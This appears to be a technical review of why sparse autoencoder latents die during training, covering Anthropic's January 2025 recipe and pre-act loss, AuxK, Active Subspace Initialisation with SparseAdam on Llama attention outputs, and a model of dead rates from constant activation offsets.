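Templeton and colleagues say they expect better training to reduce the number of dead latents, but they don't explain why so many died. They used the recipe from Anthropic's April 2024 update, which reported less than 1% dead latents and no trouble at widths up to "single digit millions". The 35% dead rate at 4 million latents is hard to reconcile with those results.

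The update mentions that the reconstruction error at the start of training grows with the number of latents, a weakness that could matter at large widths. The error grows because the contributions of many active latents add up, as in DeepMind's recipe. Anthropic has not disclosed how many dimensions Sonnet's activations have. If they had 4,096 and each decoder direction started at a length of 0.1, the first reconstruction would be about 1.3 times the input at 1 million latents, 5 times at 4 million and 41 times at 34 million. The first gradients would then strongly weaken the active latents in the wider dictionaries. But Anthropic adjusted the starting length by hand, so the real differences may have been smaller.

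The amount of training may also have contributed. The team chose the number of steps for the widest dictionary to minimize loss for a fixed amount of compute, rather than training until the loss levelled off. In its scaling experiments, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster with compute than the best number of steps, which leaves less data per latent in larger runs. Another possible cause is the L1 penalty, which Anthropic had already blamed for early deaths.

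### The January 2025 recipe

In January 2025, Anthropic published a new recipe for training SAEs and crosscoders, which are similar dictionaries that can cover several layers or models at once. The recipe changed almost every part of training.

| Setting | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Sparsity penalty | L1 | tanh |
| Penalty reaches full weight | After 5% of training | At the end of training |
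| Initial encoder | Transpose of the decoder | Transpose of the decoder, scaled by $d/m$ |
| Initial encoder biases | Zero | Set to give a chosen firing rate |
| Default learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Batch size | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Loss on silent latents | None | Pre-act loss |

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in the activations and $m$ is the width. The full loss is

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\bigl(c\, z_i \lVert v_i \rVert\bigr) + L_P,$$

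where $z_i$ is the latent's activation, $v_i$ its decoder direction and $L_P$ the pre-act loss. Anthropic sets $c$ to 4.

The tanh penalty rises steeply for weak activations and levels off at 1 for strong ones, so it roughly counts the active latents. When $z_i \lVert v_i \rVert$ is 0.1, it pushes the activation down 3.4 times as hard as an L1 penalty of the same weight. At 1, it pushes only about 0.5% as hard, so strong activations hardly shrink.

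Anthropic had tried this penalty in early 2024 and dropped it because the latents were harder to interpret. It reconsidered in June 2024 after testing TopK and Gated SAEs, which also produced many very active latents. In a blind rating of 100 latents, the team saw no clear difference in quality between these designs and ReLU SAEs. Its TopK SAEs had no auxiliary loss, so a count of their dead latents would have helped show how much TopK needs that loss, but the published table counts only the most active latents.

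DeepMind's sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds, whereas Anthropic's trains all the parameters. Anthropic's tanh penalty can therefore weaken a latent's encoder, much as L1 does, before the latent has learned a useful direction. This may be why Anthropic's recipe has a greater need for a loss on silent latents than DeepMind's.

Increasing $\lambda_S$ slowly reduces the danger early in training. It starts at zero and rises steadily until the last step, so latents have half the run to develop before the penalty reaches half its final weight. Anthropic gives that final weight as around 10 in one place and suggests 20 as a default in another. But the penalty is still rising during the last fifth of training, while the learning rate falls to zero, so latents that go silent during this period have little time to revive.

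Anthropic also estimates the threshold gradient from a much wider band of pre-activations. It scales the activations to an average length of $\sqrt{d}$ and uses a band of width 2. On that scale, DeepMind's band would be about 0.06 wide for the 3,584-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 9B. With a threshold of 0.1, Anthropic's band runs from −0.9 to 1.1, so most silent latents probably get a gradient on their thresholds. If a silent latent's decoder direction points along the remaining error, its threshold falls. A falling threshold alone can't revive a latent whose pre-activations are all negative, because the threshold stays above zero.

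### Starting every latent at a chosen firing rate

Before training, Anthropic runs part of the data through the encoder and sets each latent's bias so that the latent activates on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of inputs, where $m$ is the number of latents. About 10,000 latents are then active on each input, whatever the dictionary's size. In a dictionary of 1 million latents, each would initially activate on about 1% of inputs, or 312 times in a batch of 32,768. In a dictionary of 34 million, each would activate about 10 times per batch. In OpenAI's 16-million-latent TopK dictionary, the average latent would activate once every four batches at $k = 32$, even though the batches were four times as large.

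The method also prevents latents from starting out dead because of a large component that the activations share. OpenAI's initial shared bias served the same purpose, but Anthropic's biases correct for this component separately for each latent. The rule only makes sense for wide dictionaries, since with fewer than 10,000 latents it would require a firing rate above 100%.

Scaling the encoder by $d/m$ prevents the first reconstruction from being oversized. With a starting threshold of 0.1 and 4,096-dimensional activations spread evenly around zero, the first reconstruction would be about 0.4 times the input at 1 million latents and 0.5 times at 34 million. However, Anthropic defines $t$ as the logarithm of the threshold and says $t$ starts at 0.1, which would make the threshold 1.1 and the first reconstructions about 11 times larger.

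Later users have taken 0.1 to be the threshold itself. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, a guide to the open-source library SAELens, gives this value. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives the starting point as log 0.1, which is equivalent if that is the logarithm of the threshold.

The firing rates set at initialisation may not last long in the widest dictionaries. Because the encoder starts so small, a latent's pre-activations in the 34-million-latent example vary by only about 0.00007 around their mean. At the default learning rate, one Adam step can change the bias by 0.0002, enough to silence the latent on every input. The initialisation may therefore depend on the pre-act loss to revive such latents.

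### One silent latent under the pre-act loss

In the form that later users give, the pre-act loss is

$$L_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - p_i)\,\lVert v_i \rVert, \qquad \lambda_P = 3 \times 10^{-6},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the latent's threshold and $p_i$ its pre-activation. The loss is zero when the latent is active and grows with the distance below the threshold when it is silent. The factor $\lVert v_i \rVert$ makes the loss independent of how a latent's scale is split between its encoder and decoder.

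Take a latent with a threshold of 0.10, a decoder direction of length 0.5 and three inputs.

| | Input A | Input B | Input C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Distance below threshold | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Loss before weighting | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Gradient on the pre-activation | −0.0000015 | −0.0000015 | −0.0000015 |

The loss is largest on input C, but the gradient has the same negative value on all three inputs, so training raises all three pre-activations. The gradient on the latent's parameters raises the encoder bias, turns the encoder direction towards the inputs on which the latent is silent, lowers the threshold and shortens the decoder direction.

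These gradients are tiny, but Adam largely cancels out their small size when a latent gets no other gradients. After a long silence, the bias would rise by nearly the learning rate, 0.0002, at each step. Closing the gap of 0.04 on input A through the bias alone would take about 200 steps, or 6.6 million tokens, and the changes to the encoder and threshold should speed this up. A latent that has just gone silent would move more slowly at first, because Adam's running average still includes its earlier, larger gradients.

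Once the latent activates on input A, it gets a gradient from the reconstruction error. If its decoder direction reduces the error enough to outweigh the sparsity penalty, the latent grows stronger on similar inputs. Otherwise, training pushes it back below the threshold, and the pre-act loss starts to raise it again.

The weight has to be small because the loss also acts on latents that aren't dead. A latent that activates on one input in 10,000 is also pushed upward on the other 9,999, where it may be correct for it to be inactive. Anthropic therefore recommends scaling the weight down by the typical activation rate. By that reasoning, the weight should be even smaller in wider dictionaries, whose latents activate less often, but the recipe gives only one value.

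### The printed formula and later versions

Anthropic's printed formula uses the latent's activation $z_i$ instead of its pre-activation $p_i$. The activation is zero whenever the latent is silent, so the loss would be the same on inputs A, B and C, and the encoder would get no gradient. Training could still lower the threshold, which might revive the latent on inputs A and B, but a latent with only negative pre-activations would stay dead. The formula is probably a mistake, since the loss is named after the pre-activation.

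Other researchers have written this loss differently. *Sparse but Wrong* explicitly uses the input to JumpReLU, as in the worked example. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses the same form for transcoders, with a weight of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, ten times Anthropic's.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), a study of vision models, simplifies the loss to the sum of $-p_i$ over all latents. This version pushes up active latents as well as silent ones, and it has no lower limit, so only the other terms in the total loss stop pre-activations from growing. It also omits the decoder length, so the strength of the push depends on how a latent divides its scale between encoder and decoder. Two dictionaries "trained with the pre-act loss" may therefore have been trained quite differently.

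### How it differs from AuxK

AuxK and the pre-act loss both give silent latents a gradient, but they train them towards different things.

| | Pre-act loss | AuxK |
|---|---|---|
| Latents affected | All that are silent on an input | The highest-ranked dead latents on an input |
| Start | Immediately | After a set period of silence |
| Aim | Raise the pre-activation | Reconstruct the leftover error |
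| Latents with only negative pre-activations | Get a gradient | Usually get none |

The pre-act loss can reach latents that AuxK misses. In the worked example, a latent that was negative on all three inputs would get the same upward push as any other. The pre-act loss also applies to every dead latent, whereas AuxK selects only a limited number of them.

The pre-act loss doesn't train a latent toward a useful feature. A latent that is silent on every input has an average encoder gradient proportional to the mean activation vector, because Anthropic doesn't subtract a shared bias before encoding. The loss therefore moves the encoders of all fully dead latents in the same direction, whether or not the SAE already reconstructs that direction well. These latents keep their own decoder directions and some of their encoder differences, but they still have to learn a useful feature after they start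 activating. Under AuxK, a latent can learn a useful decoder direction before it revives. A recipe could combine the two losses, using the pre-act loss to raise the most negative pre-activations until AuxK can train those latents.

### Evidence that the recipe works

Anthropic calls the pre-act loss "extremely helpful in reducing dead features" and thinks the bias initialisation is important too. These judgements carry some weight because the team had trained some of the largest dictionaries in existence. But the update gives no dead rates, and the team says it hasn't extensively ablated its choices, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 65% dead rate the new recipe would have prevented.

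Several other changes could have affected the dead rate. The new batches are at least eight times larger, which should lower it if Bricken and colleagues were right about the causes of dead latents. However, the default learning rate is four times higher, which should raise it. To isolate the effect of the pre-act loss, Anthropic would have to train the same wide dictionary with and without it. Repeating the comparison with the biases starting at zero would show whether the initialisation matters.

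Outside users mostly report that Anthropic's recipe is easier to train than DeepMind's. Decode Research recommends at least 2 billion training tokens for DeepMind's sparsity loss and finds the tanh version somewhat easier, though it has more settings to choose. The SAELens example for Anthropic's recipe includes the pre-act loss, the wide band and the slow increase in the penalty, but not the firing-rate initialisation. At that example's width of 16,384 latents, the initialisation would make each latent activate on 61% of inputs.

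*Sparse but Wrong* also reports a test of the recipe on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were present on average. A wide range of sparsity weights produced SAEs with an L0 close to 11. A dictionary for 50 features is far too small for Anthropic's firing-rate rule, so the initialisation can't explain this result. The experiment is also weak evidence about dictionaries with millions of latents, where the average latent activates on a tiny fraction of inputs.

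Researchers have also used the recipe to train cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Anthropic used these transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* to study the computations of an 18-layer language model. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) built an open-source library that follows Anthropic's advice on initialising and training them. They trained a transcoder on Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 latents at each of 16 layers, about a million in all, using 300 million tokens.

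The transcoders trained on GPT-2 and Llama explained about 70 to 80% of the variance, in line with earlier closed-source ones. This shows that others can use the recipe at a substantial scale, but high explained variance isn't evidence of a low dead rate. SAEBench's dictionaries on Pythia, for example, preserved the model's predictions almost perfectly even though more than 90% of their latents were dead.

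A low dead count could mislead, because the pre-act loss can make a useless latent activate occasionally. Suppose a latent barely exceeds its threshold when it activates and has almost no effect on the reconstruction. Its firing rate would settle where the upward push on silent inputs balances the sparsity penalty on active ones, at about $\lambda_P / (c\lambda_S)$. With Anthropic's $\lambda_P$ and a final $\lambda_S$ of 20, the latent would activate about once in 27 million tokens, so it would probably count as dead in a 10-million-token test. With the weights in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, where $\lambda_P$ is ten times higher and $\lambda_S$ is 10, it would activate about once in 1.3 million tokens and almost certainly count as alive.

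## TopK dictionaries on Llama's attention outputs

AuxK and Anthropic's pre-act loss both act on latents that have already died. Active Subspace Initialisation (ASI) is meant to prevent latents from dying by changing their initial directions. Wang, Ge and colleagues designed it for activations that vary mostly along a limited number of directions, as described in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2026). Their widest plain TopK dictionary, trained on an attention layer of Llama 3.1 8B, had about a million latents, of which 87% were dead. With ASI and a different optimiser, the share fell below 1%.

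An attention layer moves information between tokens. Each attention layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads, and each head produces 128 numbers per token. An output matrix converts the combined 4,096 numbers into the attention output, which is the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. The researchers, at Fudan University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute, posted their study in August 2025 and revised it in February 2026.

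### How many directions the activations use

To see how widely a set of activations spreads, Wang and colleagues subtract the mean activation and apply a singular value decomposition. This gives a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The singular value $\sigma_j$ of each direction is proportional to the standard deviation of the activations along it. The effective rank summarises all $d$ singular values in one number:

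$$q_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{j=1}^{d} q_j \ln q_j\Bigr).$$

The effective rank is $d$ if the activations vary equally in all $d$ directions, and 1 if they vary in only one. With four directions and singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, it is about 3.4, or 84% of the maximum, even though the first direction accounts for 73% of the variance. The measure is lenient because it uses the singular values themselves, while variance depends on their squares. An effective rank well below the maximum therefore means the activations are heavily concentrated.

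The effective rank of attention outputs was about 60% of the full dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Wang and colleagues used 10 million activation vectors for each measurement and excluded rare vectors of extreme length. They found the same gap across the layers of Llama and in the middle layers of Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They also found it on English text, Chinese text and code.

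A second test kept only the strongest directions in the attention output and measured how well Llama still predicted text. At the middle layer, 39% of the directions were enough to recover 99% of the performance that Llama loses when the whole attention output is set to zero. Reaching the same level of recovery took 95% of the directions for MLP outputs and 97% for the residual stream.

The attention outputs have low rank partly because the heads' output subspaces overlap. The 32 heads could fill all 4,096 dimensions only if each wrote to 128 dimensions that no other head used. The February revision of *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* emphasises the output matrix, which shrinks some directions much more than others. The ICML 2026 abstract instead attributes the low rank to this overlap. These explanations are compatible, because the output matrix determines where each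 head writes.

### Effective rank and dead latents

Llama Scope is a public suite of SAEs covering every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues tested its dictionaries of 32,768 latents with an L0 of 50 for dead latents on 10 million tokens. Dead latents were common at the sites with low effective rank, which were the attention outputs of every layer and the MLP outputs of the last two. The MLP results suggest that the correlation between low effective rank and dead latents isn't specific to attention.

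The pattern didn't hold in Google DeepMind's earlier ReLU SAEs on Gemma 7B, where attention outputs generally had fewer dead latents than the residual stream or the MLP outputs. Those SAEs used resampling, which may have hidden the effect. Where researchers record the activations could also matter, since the heads' outputs are less compressed before they pass through the output matrix.

The team then trained its own TopK dictionaries at three widths and three values of $k$. The table shows the percentage of dead latents in dictionaries with 16,384 latents (before the arrow) and 65,536 latents (after the arrow).

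| Activations | Effective rank | $k = 32$ | $k = 64$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 7 | 57% | 84.8 → 94.0 | 67.0 → 83.0 | 49.9 → 64.8 |
| Attention, layer 15 | 61% | 68.7 → 87.2 | 41.7 → 67.4 | 15.1 → 37.1 |
| Attention, layer 23 | 65% | 58.5 → 78.8 | 41.6 → 67.1 | 21.9 → 52.7 |
| Residual stream, layer 7 | 89% | 1.6 → 17.1 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 88% | 27.0 → 61.3 | 1.7 → 18.8 | 0.1 → 0.4 |
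| Residual stream, layer 23 | 89% | 0.1 → 1.4 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

These runs almost certainly didn't use AuxK. In a separate experiment on layer 15's attention outputs, dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained with AuxK had at most about 115 dead latents (0.4%). Some other training setting must also differ between the two experiments, because a plain TopK dictionary in the separate experiment had 37% dead latents at $k = 60$, while one of the same width in the series above had 55% at $k = 64$.

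At every layer, width and $k$, the attention outputs had more dead latents than the residual stream. Within each type of activation, however, effective rank predicts dead latents poorly. The three residual streams have almost the same effective rank, yet at $k = 32$ and 65,536 latents, 17%, 61% and 1% of their latents were dead. Among the attention outputs, layer 23 has a higher effective rank than layer 15 but more dead latents at $k = 128$.

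Sparsity and width can matter as much as the type of activation function. On layer 15's residual stream at $k = 32$, the share of dead latents rose from 27% to 61% as the dictionary became four times wider. At $k = 128$, it stayed below 1% at every width. The length of the test doesn't explain this difference, because even at $k = 32$ in the widest dictionary, the average latent would activate about 4,900 times in 10 million tokens.

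At low $k$, making a dictionary wider can add very few live latents. On layer 7's attention outputs at $k = 32$, the dictionary of 16,384 latents had about 2,500 live ones. The dictionary of 65,536 had about 3,900, an increase of only 1,400 from about 49,000 additional latents.

*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) used an auxiliary loss to reduce dead latents in TopK dictionaries on a weather-forecasting model. The reduction still took much longer at lower $k$, especially in wide dictionaries.

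### Starting in the active subspace

With ordinary tied initialisation, each latent's direction starts at random. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has a small component along every direction in the space, including those along which the activations hardly vary. ASI removes most of these unused components before training:

1. Collect a batch of activations and subtract their mean.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition and keep the $d_{\text{init}}$ directions with the largest singular values. These span the active subspace.
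3. Draw random decoder directions as usual.
4. Project each decoder direction onto the active subspace.
5. Copy the projected decoder into the encoder.

If the columns of $V_a$ are the directions kept in step 2, the projection and the copy are

$$v_i \leftarrow V_a V_a^{\top} v_i, \qquad w_i \leftarrow v_i.$$

Training then proceeds as usual, and the latents can leave the active subspace if that reduces the loss.

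As a three-dimensional example of what the projection removes, suppose the activations vary only along the first two axes and a latent starts with the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). On the input (2, 0, 0), its pre-activation is 1.2 and it writes (0.72, 0, 0.96). The 0.96 on the third axis is all error. After the projection, the latent's direction is (0.6, 0, 0). Its pre-activation is still 1.2, but it now writes (0.72, 0, 0), and the squared error falls from 2.56 to 1.64.

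The result is similar at full size, where Wang and colleagues kept 768 of the 4,096 directions in their scaling experiments. On average, 81% of a random direction's squared length lies outside a subspace of that size. A randomly initialized latent therefore writes mostly along directions that contribute little to the activations, and training has to correct this before the latent can be useful.

The example also suggests that the ranking of pre-activations at the start of training may be similar with and without ASI. A latent's pre-activation depends on the activations' component along its encoder direction, and the directions ASI removes contribute little to that component. If so, ASI helps mainly by making selected latents more useful, rather than by changing which latents TopK selects first. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

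On layer 15's attention outputs, both the dead rate and the reconstruction error fell as the team reduced $d_{\text{init}}$ from 4,096. Values from 256 to 2,048 worked well. Performance deteriorated with much smaller subspaces, and the team suggests this is because the latents start too close together and miss information they need.

In a control experiment, starting the latents in a random subspace instead of the active one increased the dead rate, the reconstruction error and the damage to Llama's predictions. Restricting the latents to fewer dimensions is therefore harmful unless the activations vary along those dimensions.

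The evidence so far suggests that ASI doesn't make a dictionary miss more features in the weaker directions. Wang and colleagues compared two dictionaries that differed only in whether they used ASI, and found almost no live latents pointing mainly into the weak directions in either. The reconstruction error in those directions was 0.00334 with ASI and 0.00350 without it. Both dictionaries may be missing faint features there, or there may be no separate features to find.

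### Stale momentum and SparseAdam

A good starting direction doesn't protect a latent from bad updates later in training. Wang and colleagues identify stale momentum in the Adam optimiser as a second cause of dead latents, following Bricken, Davies and colleagues' *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023). With the settings in these experiments, Adam updates its two running averages for each weight by

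$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad u \leftarrow 0.999\,u + 0.001\,g^2,$$

where $g$ is the current gradient, and each step is about $m/\sqrt{u}$ times the learning rate.

According to the paper, momentum accumulates while a latent is inactive and causes a disproportionately large update when it activates again. In these equations, however, both averages shrink while the latent is inactive, because $g$ is zero. The update can still be large because a new gradient has much more weight in Adam's $m$ than in its $u$.

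Suppose a latent has been inactive for so long that both averages are close to zero. If it then activates in one batch, $m$ becomes $0.1\,g$ and $\sqrt{u}$ becomes about $0.032\,|g|$. The resulting step is about 3.2 times the learning rate, whereas a steady gradient would produce a step equal to the learning rate. If the latent becomes inactive again, $m$ shrinks by only a tenth at each step, so the weights keep moving in the same direction for dozens of steps. That one batch moves them by about 32 times the learning rate in total.

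The team's scaling experiments used Adam with a learning rate of 0.00004, which makes the total about 0.0013 per weight. A typical weight in a unit-length direction with 4,096 dimensions is about 0.016, so a single batch could change it by about 8%. If that batch was unrepresentative, the latent might end up pointing in a direction where TopK never selects it again. This calculation ignores Adam's constant $\varepsilon$, which would make the steps smaller if the gradients were tiny.

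SparseAdam is a variant of Adam that updates a latent's weights and running averages only when the latent has a nonzero gradient. While the latent is inactive, its weights don't drift and its averages don't decay, so when it activates again, a gradient of typical size produces a step of typical size.

The problem should be worse in wide dictionaries. With a million latents, $k = 50$ and batches of 4,096 tokens, there are about 205,000 activations per batch, so the average latent activates only once every five batches. Rarer latents may go thousands of batches without activating.

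SparseAdam and ASI can keep latents from dying but, unlike AuxK, neither can revive a latent that never activates.

### From 16,000 to a million latents

Wang and colleagues tested these methods on layer 15's attention outputs, using dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents. They trained each dictionary on 2.5 billion tokens at $k = 50$ and chose the learning rates separately for Adam and SparseAdam. For AuxK, they used OpenAI's weight of 1/32 and selected up to 512 dead latents per input, after trying other limits.

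In the plain TopK dictionary with a million latents, 87% were dead despite tied initialisation, leaving about 136,000 live. The average latent would activate nearly 500 times in the test's 10 million tokens, so the test was long enough to identify dead latents.

ASI reconstructed the activations better than plain TopK and AuxK at every width, but in the largest dictionaries, ASI alone left more latents dead than AuxK did. Only ASI combined with SparseAdam brought the dead rate at a million latents below 1%, and this combination also gave the lowest reconstruction error. The paper plots AuxK's dead rate at this width but gives no percentage in its text.

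The million-latent dictionary had about 2,400 training tokens per latent, the same as OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary, so it is a fair small-scale counterpart in that respect. But OpenAI used much larger batches and trained on the residual stream, where dictionaries usually have fewer dead latents than on attention outputs. The result therefore doesn't show whether ASI and SparseAdam would have lowered OpenAI's 7% dead-latent rate.

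### What the revived latents contribute

AuxK and ASI both remove nearly all dead latents from narrower dictionaries, so the dictionaries' quality can be compared at almost equal dead rates. The table shows averages over three runs with 32,768 latents on layer 15's attention outputs.

| $k$ | Dead latents: plain TopK | AuxK | ASI | Normalised MSE: plain TopK | AuxK | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
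| 40 | 20,395 | 37 | 11 | 0.363 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 50 | 16,144 | 55 | 4 | 0.334 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| 60 | 12,239 | 76 | 3 | 0.311 | 0.306 | 0.300 |
| 70 | 8,855 | 115 | 2 | 0.293 | 0.291 | 0.286 |

At $k = 70$, AuxK reduced the dead share from 27% to 0.4%, but the reconstruction error fell by only 0.8%. ASI left about 113 fewer dead latents than AuxK, a negligible difference in a dictionary of this size, but reduced the error by 2.5%. Neither the number of live latents nor the variation between runs can explain that gap. In 15 runs of each method at $k = 50$, ASI had a clearly lower error than both alternatives.

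Wang and colleagues conclude that the latents AuxK revives contribute little to reconstruction. This fits the results at $k = 70$, but at $k = 40$ AuxK reduced the error by 5.5%. Its revived latents can therefore be useful when a large share of the dictionary would otherwise be dead.

ASI's error was 1.7 to 1.8% lower than AuxK's at all four values of $k$, even though AuxK has far fewer latents to revive as $k$ rises. Weak revived latents may therefore be only part of the reason for ASI's advantage, since the gap should narrow at higher $k$ if they were the whole reason. ASI might also improve latents that would have survived without it, because it gives every latent a better starting direction.

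Results from other layers separate the dead count from reconstruction quality even more clearly. These dictionaries also had 32,768 latents.

| Attention outputs | Dead latents: plain TopK | AuxK | ASI | Normalised MSE: plain TopK | AuxK | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 7 | 25,836 | 98 | 5,308 | 0.329 | 0.298 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 15,542 | 332 | 27 | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.201 |
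| Qwen3 8B, layer 8 | 19,048 | 4 | 7 | 0.312 | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 26 | 16,286 | 66 | 566 | 0.301 | 0.281 | 0.281 |

In layer 7 of Llama, ASI left 16% of the dictionary dead and AuxK only 0.3%, but the ASI dictionary had a 3% lower reconstruction error and did less damage to Llama's predictions. Wang and colleagues suggest that so many ASI latents died because $d_{\text{init}}$ was the same for every layer, although layer 7 has a lower effective rank. A smaller subspace might have worked better there.

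Plain TopK had by far the most dead latents in every row of both tables, and always the highest error. A high dead count is a useful warning that something has gone wrong, but the count can't be used to rank two dictionaries whose latents are mostly alive.

A latent for a rare concept can reduce reconstruction error on only a few tokens, so it barely lowers the average error even if it is exactly what a researcher is looking for. Judging whether the latents revived by AuxK are worthless would therefore require looking at what they represent.

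The paper's interpretability test compares ASI with plain TopK, so it doesn't answer this question. In a blind rating of 50 latents from each, 31 of the ASI latents and 30 of the plain TopK latents had a clear pattern with at most two exceptions. Samples this small could miss a moderate difference in quality, but the result gives no sign that ASI keeps latents alive by filling the dictionary with meaningless ones.

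### Where the initialisation fails

The paper describes low effective dimensionality as "a root cause" of dead latents, but the evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests. The link to effective rank is a correlation, and an earlier version of the paper acknowledges that the causal mechanism is unclear. The experiments with ASI are stronger evidence because they change the initial directions while keeping the activations the same. They show that poor initial directions cause many latents to die on attention outputs, but not why only some latents recover, or whether low rank would cause the same problem under a different training recipe.

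ASI brought little benefit on layer 15's residual stream, which has an effective rank of 88%. Wang and colleagues expected this because the residual stream has fewer dead latents to begin with, but their plain TopK dictionaries still had 27 to 61% dead latents on this same stream at $k = 32$. A high dead rate therefore doesn't mean ASI will help. The researchers instead recommend using it where the smallest singular values fall off steeply.

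ASI also fails when training starts with many active latents and gradually reduces the number. It made little difference when the team trained JumpReLU SAEs with Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, which aims for about 10,000 active latents per input at the start. But it worked when the team set the encoder biases to zero and kept the sparsity penalty constant, so that L0 was low from early in training.

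ASI also failed with TopK when $k$ started high and decreased during training, a schedule that Llama Scope used. ASI might therefore have done little for the Llama Scope dictionaries whose dead latents helped motivate it.

Wang and colleagues observed that if L0 stays very high for long, for instance at around half the number of dimensions, latents drift out of the active subspace and lose their starting advantage by the time L0 reaches its target. They suggest projecting the activations themselves onto the active subspace and training the SAE there. This prevents the drift because the smaller space has no weak directions for the latents to drift into. Once L0 is low enough, the projection can become part of the SAE's weights, and training can continue on the full activations.

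The method also works outside SAEs, on Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which replaces an attention layer with many more simple heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these heads can die, as SAE latents can. Wang and colleagues trained a Lorsa with 32,768 heads on 800 million tokens, initializing each head in the active subspace of one of Llama's original heads. This substantially reduced the number of dead heads and improved reconstruction.

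Effective rank can also be high when variance is distributed very unevenly. Suppose one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space accounts for 90% of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally. The effective rank would still be 83% of the maximum, close to that of Llama's residual streams. Projecting onto the 768 directions with the most variance would keep the dominant one, so latents aligned with it could still outrank the others. Simon and colleagues found that ASI doesn't meaningfully reduce dead latents on genome-model activations with a single dominant direction.

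## One TopK recipe on language, vision, protein and genome models

Active Subspace Initialisation fits an SAE's starting directions to the activations of a particular layer. Simon and colleagues, at Stanford and Columbia, instead trained TopK SAEs with the same number of latents (8,192) and the same $k$ (64) on language, vision, protein and genome models. For each model they tried several learning rates and kept the run with the lowest reconstruction error.

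The researchers could train a dictionary without dead latents for every language model, but for many of the protein and vision models, most latents were dead even in the best run. The kind of model doesn't fully explain the difference, because the same recipe left over 80% of latents dead in early layers of the protein model ESM3 and under 20% in later ones. Most of the latents were dead before the first training step, although the researchers had expected to find training slowly breaking down.

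### A constant part in every pre-activation

In the layers with many dead latents, a few coordinates of the activation vector are large and nearly the same on every input. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent's encoder direction has length one, so the varying coordinates together rarely change its pre-activation by more than about 4. If the direction's entry for the large coordinate is 0.01, that coordinate adds 10 and the pre-activation is positive on every input, while an entry of −0.01 makes it negative on every input. Only latents whose entry is close to zero respond to what the input contains.

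The same split works for any activations. With all biases at zero, as in the standard runs at the start,

$$p_i = w_i \cdot x = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation vector. The shift is the same for every input, and only the signal varies. Simon and colleagues measure how far the shifts dominate by the outlier severity

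$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. It makes no difference whether one coordinate has a mean of 1,000 or ten coordinates have a mean of 316, because $\lVert \mu \rVert$ is the same. In their examples, $\gamma$ is below 1 for GPT-2 and about 15 for AlphaFold3.

### Two death rates from one ratio

The share of latents that start out dead follows from $\gamma$. The encoder directions start as random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions. Their projections onto $\mu$ are approximately normal, and so the latents' shifts have mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert \mu \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. By the same argument, a latent's signal typically has a standard deviation of about $\lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{d}$.

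A latent with a negative shift passes ReLU if the signal outweighs the shift on at least one of $N$ test inputs. The researchers place the limit where they would expect exactly one such input. If the signal is normal, this is $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For their 100,000 test inputs, $C$ is 4.26. A latent is therefore dead if its shift is below $-C \lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{d}$, and the share of latents with such a shift is

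$$P(\text{dead under ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The number of dimensions cancels out, which lets them compare AlphaFold3's 384-dimensional activations with 4,096-dimensional ones.

Under TopK, a latent has to outrank others as well as be positive. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts differ so much between latents that the signal hardly changes the ranking, and nearly the same $k$ latents win on every input. The bar is then the shift that only a share $k/n$ of latents exceed, which lies $t = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations above zero. Putting this bar in place of zero gives

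$$P(\text{dead under TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

With $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t$ is about 2.42.

| $\gamma$ | Dead under ReLU | Dead under TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |
| Limit for very large $\gamma$ | 50% | 99.2% |

The TopK column includes the latents in the ReLU column, because a latent that is always negative can't enter the top $k$. At $\gamma = 5$, about 20% of latents are always negative, and another 74% are sometimes positive but never reach the top $k$. In the limit, the same 64 latents are active on every input and the rest are dead.

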